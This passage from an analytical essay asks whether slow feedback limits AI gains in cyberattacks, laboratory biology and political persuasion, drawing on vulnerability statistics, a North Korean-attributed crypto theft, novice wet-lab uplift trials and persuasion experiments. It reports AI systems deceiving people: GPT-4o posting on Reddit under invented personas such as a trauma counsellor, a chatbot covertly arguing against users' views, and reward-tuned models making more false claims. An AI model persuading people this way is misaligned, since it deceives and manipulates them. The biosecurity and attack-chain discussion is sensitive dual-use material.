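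The attacker would need a simulator of the physical process, and its accuracy would depend on measurements from that plant or a similar one. Plant owners sometimes have such simulators for training their operators. An attacker who stole one would skip much of the slow work, as would someone who stole nuclear test data.

### More flaws, and the same share exploited

If finding flaws is compute-gated, the number of known flaws should rise as AI systems improve and more people use them, and it has. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI. The growth surprised specialists. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams,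 had raised its forecast for the whole year to only about 66,000. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST's researchers attributed the increase to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a general decline in software quality.

Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

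- 1.4% of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025 is about 670.
- 1.4% of the 100,222 recorded by 13 November 2026 is about 1,400.

VulnCheck's actual count for 2026 was 1,363 with six weeks of the year left. Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase. They found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

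The 1.4% depends partly on what researchers look for, so it doesn't measure attackers' skill. If researchers used AI to report another 100,000 trivial flaws, the share would fall by half with no change in attackers' abilities. An intruder also needs only one way in. The count treats a flaw used against one company the same as one used against 10,000, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

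Timing also distorts the share. For exploited flaws, the median time from publication to exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, so many flaws published this autumn have not had time to be counted as exploited. The shorter delay is probably better evidence than the share that attackers are improving, although it could also mean that more attackers are trying.

Attackers' use of AI so far seems to depend little on discovering new flaws. Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that software makers had already fixed and announced, but that some customers hadn't yet patched. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of November, experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with discovery. *UK cyber agency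 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks later the centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence, and their costs had fallen.

### Months of preparation for a theft that took hours

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how slow the human part of an operation can be. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) sets out the company's account:

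1. In June, an engineer on the team that builds Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a company that didn't exist and even met its supposed chief executive by video. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
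3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they began moving money. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

More computing power would have done little to speed up that summer's operation, because the hackers had to wait for an engineer to want a new job, answer their approach and turn up to interviews. A group that needs about four months for each operation, and works on one at a time, can complete only three a year. Persuading people is also a separate skill with its own feedback problems.

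Patient attackers work on several targets at once, though. Binance says it detected and blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. AI systems could run many more approaches in parallel, and the attackers needed only one to succeed. This would shorten the wait until some victim responded, even though no individual victim would respond sooner.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

Defenders face slow feedback too. Martin quotes the NCSC's Dave Chismon, who writes that defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state", whereas an attacker's program either works or doesn't. A quiet month may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do defenders more harm. A failed attack usually leaves the attacker free to try again, but a faulty patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive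 action and take responsibility for it, which makes full automation difficult.

Defenders have one large advantage because they own the original system and can make the best copy of it. AISI spent two weeks having AI models search a test version of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. In that setting, defenders get feedback about as fast as attackers do, and the delay comes afterwards, when somebody has to change the live system.

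Writing a repair, which took an AIxCC system 45 minutes on average, is only the start of that work. The program's maintainers then have to check that the repair doesn't break anything else and release a new version. Every organisation that uses the program has to test and install it, often at a time when it can tolerate an interruption. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gives federal agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws. Attackers can be faster. The security firm CrowdStrike observed that when a working demonstration of a flaw had been published, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

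AI-assisted discovery has made the queue much longer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI in its Glasswing programme. In November 2026 VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a confirmed fix after seven months. At that average rate, fixing the rest would take about 13 years, though the true figure is probably much lower because many of the reports may be recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't yet show. More computing power will lengthen the queue unless testing and installation also speed up.

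Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and some are changing how they work. The developers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, now ask people to report minor flaws publicly so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of the reports they received in recent years were below "high" severity. Publishing a minor flaw before anyone has fixed it carries some risk, but curl's developers prefer that risk to a private queue they can't keep up with.

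## Laboratory biology, where experiments take days or weeks

Laboratory biology involves knowing the science and planning the work, designing the material on a computer, carrying out the procedure by hand, and predicting how an organism will respond. A computer can check some of this work in seconds, and an AI system can practise planning and design much as it practises coding. Other work depends on living cells, so someone has to go into a laboratory and wait to find out whether a procedure worked or what it did to an organism. The waits in this table are approximate.

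| Part of the work | What shows success | Wait for a result | Is there a simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and planning | A match with a known answer, or an expert's approval | Seconds to hours | An automated judge can mark a plan but can't show that it works |
| Computer-based design | A software check, then a physical test | Seconds for the check, days or weeks for the test | Good for whether the parts fit together, much poorer for whether the result works |
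| Hands-on execution | Healthy cells or the intended product | Hours to weeks | Videos help, but nothing replaces practice |
| How an organism behaves | A response in cells, animals or people | Days to years | Early models of single cells, and little for whole organisms |

Slow feedback protects less against copying known biology than against inventing new biology. Someone who repeats a published procedure benefits from slow experiments that other people have already done, but someone who wants an organism to do something new has to run new ones.

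### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, language models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher who helped run the trial described here (METR, 2026). But nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do the lab work. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

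Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the largest and longest trial of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how it worked:

1. The organisers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models.
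2. They assigned 77 people at random to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.
3. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones.
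4. They worked on five tasks, with low-risk materials, that together stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.
5. Assessors marked the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

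With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. At the two ends of the 95% confidence interval, AI access would cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiply it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

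The results are more favourable to AI when the tasks are considered separately, with the AI group having the higher success rate in four of the five. In the cell-growing task, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the people who had attended nearly every session. When they broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on all of them except the final step of assembling DNA.

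Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access most likely raised the success rate a little, but it may have lowered it, and it very probably didn't triple it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison they had registered in advance.

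The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Good advice let people skip some attempts that would have failed, but the cells grew no faster.

The overall result surprised most specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions from 77 people, whose median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for beginners, although 17 is a small sample. After hearing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large, human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

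### Mistakes made before anyone picked up a pipette

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They wanted to check whether success rates were low because laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't pass on. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many people in the AI group had already gone wrong at an earlier stage that involved no laboratory work.

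Before starting the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a method for joining them. Anyone who knows the rules can work this out on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the materials they requested included the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt.

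| AI group in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people reached the laboratory stage with a workable plan, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The new count reduces the 56 to 29, which nearly doubles the success rate to 41% and makes the hands-on work look like less of a barrier.

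This weakens the tacit knowledge explanation but doesn't rule it out. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were trying something that couldn't have worked, however skilled they were. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the 31 might have failed at the bench even if they had made the right choices. The 41% could also be too high because people who saw through bad advice may have been more careful at the bench.

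If those 31 people had been as good at the bench as the 29, and everyone had chosen correctly, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be about a third of the AI group, though only for this one task. Completing the core workflow also required success at the other two tasks.

The mistakes did extra damage because the wrong pieces and clumsy technique can make an experiment fail in much the same way. A beginner with an impossible plan might therefore spend weeks improving their technique. A correct answer from the model at the start would have prevented those attempts, and a program can check such an answer in seconds. This part of the skill is probably limited by computing power, even though the people in the trial experienced it as a series of slow failures in the laboratory.

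Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope much better with badly written questions, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that the AI group's success rate would be only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis came out, and I expect they would be higher now.

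### The same models on computer-based tasks

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience questions and coding problems from eight tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants used language models, while others used the internet alone. The models were from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

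AI access raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, and the two percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On many tests, the models working alone did better than the novices using them.

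AI access did not help novices on one test, a long virology problem, where they scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. The test also had technical problems, including a missing section in the instructions, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, much of the uplift on other tests came from models finding and explaining existing written material.

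The two studies are compatible because one measured the share of questions that people answered correctly, and the other measured the share of people who finished three demanding tasks. A person who goes from getting one step in twenty right to one in six has improved a lot, but is still very unlikely to complete a long procedure. Zhang and colleagues call the effect in a physical laboratory an open question.

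### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a lack of practical skill would protect the public from a determined beginner. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

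The Active Site trial offers some support for this. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, even with a working laboratory, free materials and eight weeks. The groups with and without AI access both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may work better than text for learning skills such as keeping equipment sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. By the end, participants with AI access thought it less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had come to think it would have helped them more.

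Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. With four other contributors, they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long each takes to learn:

- **Manual techniques:** days with supervision, or weeks without it.
- **Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time:** weeks to months.
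- **Recognising common failures:** weeks to months.
- **Adapting a procedure to new equipment or a different organism:** months to years.
- **Diagnosing failures that no manual describes:** years.

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they argue that the easier skills are too common to be one, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 and even school students learn basic laboratory work. They also think the simplest routes to misuse need only those skills.

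The trial's results support them on one point. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices succeeded using only the internet. The trial's 39 four-hour sessions came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which is near the bottom of Jia and colleagues' range for learning to carry out a whole procedure. A low success rate after four weeks is therefore weak evidence of what the same people could do after a year.

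In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Experts had also simplified some of the tasks, particularly DNA assembly.

On this evidence, a lack of basic skills seems more likely to delay someone by weeks or months than to stop them permanently. The case that a lack of expert judgement is a barrier is stronger, but a trial with beginners can't show how much AI would help someone who already has most of that judgement. A trained biologist needs help with fewer things and is better at spotting wrong advice. The researcher writing for METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

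### Choosing the next experiment

Expert judgement includes deciding what to try next, and each poor decision in a slow field can waste weeks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 such decisions from real drug and genetics research. Each agent received the records the laboratory had at the time and had to recommend what to do. Graders compared its answer with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each task.

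The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria. These are average scores for whole answers, so they don't measure how often the agents chose the right experiment. Across all five agents tested, answers met 47% of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

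The agents seemed to have much of the knowledge they needed. Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had. It then got all five right. One of the added sentences advised putting first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander, and the score for that task rose from 20% to 75%.

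Each hinted task had only one run, and whoever wrote the hints knew the answers. But the result suggests that the agents' trouble was applying knowledge, and practice on old laboratory records might fix that without new experiments. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, sells such data, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

As with election campaigns, though, old records don't show what would have happened after a different choice. An agent trained on them could learn to choose as well as the scientists did, but to choose better it would often need somebody to run the experiments they rejected.

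Agents also have to read results correctly before they can learn from them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Scientific papers tend to show the clearest images, so a model trained mostly on papers may have seen few ambiguous ones.

### What robots can speed up

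Better choices reduce the number of experiments, and automation can make each one quicker. The time for one round of an experiment is roughly

round time = waiting for people and machines + handling + biology

where the last term covers growth, infection or the course of a disease. Robots reduce the first two terms. They work at night, don't get bored and can start the next experiment as soon as the last one ends.

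Suppose a cell experiment takes five days in a queue, two days for handling and analysis, and 14 days for the cells to grow. That makes 21 days a round, or about 17 rounds a year. If robots cut the queueing, handling and analysis from seven days to one, a round takes 15 days, and about 24 fit in a year. Even perfect robots couldn't get a round below 14 days. But if the cells needed only an hour to grow, the same robots would make each round nearly seven times faster.

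This is one reason to be careful with reports of very fast automated laboratories. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots and an AI agent work at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The A-Lab makes new materials from powders, which doesn't require growing anything.

A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can also halt work at the A-Lab until a graduate student, alerted in the middle of the night, logs in to fix it. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could switch it on. The lab's scientists also had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials it reported were new. Faster experiments don't help much if people still need a long time to interpret the results.

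Faults would do more damage in slow biology experiments. If a run has 50 robotic steps and each works 99% of the time, only about 61% of runs finish without help. Somebody can restart a one-hour run with little delay, but a fault that ruins a culture on the tenth day loses ten days of work.

Many laboratories have owned simpler machines for years. Mahajan (2026), in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, gives the example of liquid handlers, which move tiny amounts of liquid between hundreds of small wells. They can repeat a step thousands of times, but someone has to program them for each new task. After talking to many people in the industry, Mahajan concludes that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating. If AI agents take over the programming, more procedures could become worth automating.

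These machines also run more attempts per round and make them more consistent, which reduces noise, but they don't shorten the wait for the first result.

In October 2026 Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described AI agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results in the next round of designs. The agents found proteins that bind very tightly to cancer targets. Binding suits this kind of repeated testing because a machine can measure it without waiting for a disease to develop. But it is a proxy, a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, and many molecules that bind to a target never become useful medicines.

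In an earlier experiment, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of real tests, and the model came up with a new mechanism. So a language model can learn from laboratory results, at least on a simple system with a clear measure of success.

Biologists still have to wait for their experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey probably included too many frequent AI users, but they would notice this change first. It also comes fairly close to asking practitioners what they are short of, which is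 the practical substitute for the ten-times test.

The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments, and becomes much harder when animals are involved. Robots could feed the animals and record their condition, but they couldn't speed up an illness that takes three weeks to develop. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, expect AI systems in medicine to need ways to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback over days to months.

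### Predicting how cells will respond

The remaining way to avoid the wait is to predict how cells will respond. A good enough computer model of a cell would let an AI system try thousands of changes in an afternoon and send only the best to the laboratory. To build such models, developers have trained large neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells.

A fair test compares such a network with a simple rule. If switching on one gene raises a measurement by two units and switching on another raises it by three, the rule predicts that switching on both will raise it by five. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with simple baselines like this one, and none of the models did better. The models were predicting changes in gene activity, which is far easier than predicting the course of an infection.

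That result is more than a year old, and newer models may have overtaken the baselines. Training data can also grow quickly, because a laboratory can make thousands of genetic changes in one batch of cells and measure them all at once. A useful simulator therefore seems more likely to come soon for single cells in a dish than for any other part of biology.

For now, even much simpler organisms have to be tested physically. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that researchers have used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria, but had to make the viruses to find out which designs worked. Whole animals are harder to predict because their organs and immune systems affect one another, and each new record of how a disease develops takes weeks or months to collect. Of the four kinds of laboratory work, predicting how a whole organism will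 respond has the strongest case for being held back by slow feedback.

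## Persuasion, where opinions are quick to measure and lasting effects are not

A researcher can find out in about ten minutes whether a chatbot has changed someone's opinion. Finding out whether the change lasts takes months, and nobody may ever know whether it changed an election result. How much slow feedback limits an AI system's ability to persuade therefore depends on which of these outcomes matters. The figures in this table are approximate.

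| Outcome | Wait for a result | Rounds of practice in a year | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion just after a chat | 10 minutes | Hundreds, with enough volunteers | Answers vary for many other reasons |
| Opinion a month later | 1 month | 12 | The effect fades, so differences are harder to see |
| Giving money or signing a petition | Minutes for a small act, months for a habit | Hundreds for small acts, a few for habits | Small acts may be a poor guide to large ones |
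| Result of a national election | 2 to 5 years | Less than one | Nobody can rerun the election without the AI |

### Ten times the computing power, or 56,000 conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came close to running the ten-times test on persuasion. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

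Models trained with ten times the computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1. The gain was 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way. Among models that AI companies had tuned by their own methods, it was only 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. The companies' tuning seems to have mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

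To test feedback, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, which is a model that predicts how well an attempt will score:

1. They collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and recorded how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
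4. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Having a reward model choose among 12 possible replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. The smallest rose from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. The companies' models gained only about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the 12 replies these models write may be too similar for the choice to make much difference. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect.

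On open models, then, data on real outcomes added more to persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in computing power did. But this doesn't quite meet the ten-times test, because it compares ten times the computing power with going from no conversations to 56,283, and doesn't show what the next half a million conversations would add. The method also uses extra computing power, since the model writes 12 replies for every one it sends.

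One of the largest improvements came from changing the instructions, without a bigger model or a reward model. When the researchers told models to argue with facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. The researchers had to test eight strategies on real people to learn this, but one round of testing was enough.

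Those 56,283 conversations were also fairly easy to get. At an average of nine minutes each, they took about 8,400 hours of people's time, which a thousand people chatting at once could complete in a long working day. At £12 an hour, a typical rate for such studies, they would cost about £100,000, and ten times as many would cost about £1 million. Persuasion in a single chat may therefore be feedback-gated without being slow to improve, because although the reactions have to come from real people, a developer can buy them quickly and in bulk.

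Training on opinion alone rewards whatever persuades people, whether or not it is true. The reward model slightly reduced the accuracy of the open models' claims. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than before, so the false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people aren't inherently less susceptible to misleading AI than to informative AI. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed its effect on people's beliefs.

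### Beating champion debaters by writing faster

By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI systems still moved listeners' opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

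Much of the AI's lead came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had been coached by then. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each mattered, and slowing the AI down also made it seem more human. But the results give little reason to think the models had learned to understand people better than a champion debater does.

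The coaching was a small test of how much people gain from fast feedback. A computer program showed 43 of the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and what the AI would have written instead. After two four-hour sessions, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. Each debater had held only about 18 scored conversations in the first contest, which is probably too few to tell a good tactic from a receptive listener, while a developer can pool tens of thousands of conversations.

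### What remains after a month

In the 2025 experiments, about 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Lasting persuasion is harder to practise both because of the wait and because effects fade, which shrinks the differences between good and bad attempts. Suppose two versions of a chatbot differ by 2 points just after the conversation. Because opinions are noisy, a developer needs about 4,900 people to detect that difference. If 40% of every effect survives the month, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points and the developer needs about 30,000 people. If only a seventh survives, as in the later follow-up, the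 number rises to about 240,000.

A developer could avoid all this if opinion after ten minutes were a good proxy for opinion after ten months. The follow-up mildly supports that idea, since AI systems were more persuasive than people both at first and at the follow-up, and at least as large a share of their effect lasted. But that only compares AI systems with people. The one-month follow-up in 2025 covered conversations from before the reward model existed, so it couldn't show whether picking the most persuasive of 12 replies produces lasting changes.

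### From opinions to actions

Some actions are as quick to measure as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the experiments found no correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on actions. Giving people information worked well on their opinions but didn't seem to be what made them act. A reward model trained on opinions might therefore be poorly suited to getting people to act, but a developer could train one on petition signatures instead.

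Larger commitments are harder to test. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus and could detect neither effect.

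In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a Forethought article, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not be good evidence of how people really give. The canvassers' firm once raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Nobody has tested whether the AI would keep its lead when people are deciding whether to give £36 of their own money or make a monthly payment.

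### Getting anyone to listen

Researchers pay people to talk to an AI in experiments, but a campaign has to persuade people to start the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that winning someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–$75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect when AI makes the conversation itself almost free.

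Early results from the 2026 US midterm elections fit this view. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used AI chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) examines what happens if a company controls a chatbot that people already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began quietly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

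The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, answers shifted by about 1 percentage point with the quiet persuasion and 21 with the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. About 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Adjusting for people who never received the argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The quiet arguments were also short. Conversations that raised basic income typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject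 were no more persuaded than the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much influence disappears between the study and the street:

opinions changed = people contacted × share who engage × change per conversation × share that lasts

If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% reply, the conversation changes 21% of their minds and 40% of those changes last a month, the campaign gains about 140 votes. That estimate is probably too high, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and most of the voters who replied soon stopped replying.

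Attention is hard to get mainly because people have limited time and interest, and rival campaigns compete for both, rather than because feedback is slow. A campaign can see within hours who answered a message, so it can test thousands of opening lines in a week. Political talk is rare even among people who choose to use AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

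AI may be more persuasive where people are already willing to listen. Linch describes a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Researchers had GPT-4o post under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, and its accounts seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users. OpenAI had earlier paid people to compare GPT-4o's arguments with forum posts, and the model ranked ahead of only about 78%. The accounts had to keep up their lies only for a short exchange, which is much easier than deceiving someone for months.

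Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI systems' overall persuasive ability is between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

### How much the missing evidence proves

Tadepalli concludes that success in studies hasn't translated into real-world persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign governments don't seem to have done much better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

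Seeing no effect on an election is good evidence against very large effects and weak evidence against small ones. Suppose analysts would notice a ten-point effect nine times out of ten. If they see nothing, the odds of such an effect fall to a tenth of what they were. A half-point effect can decide a close race, but if analysts would notice it only one time in ten, seeing nothing leaves its odds at nine-tenths of what they were.

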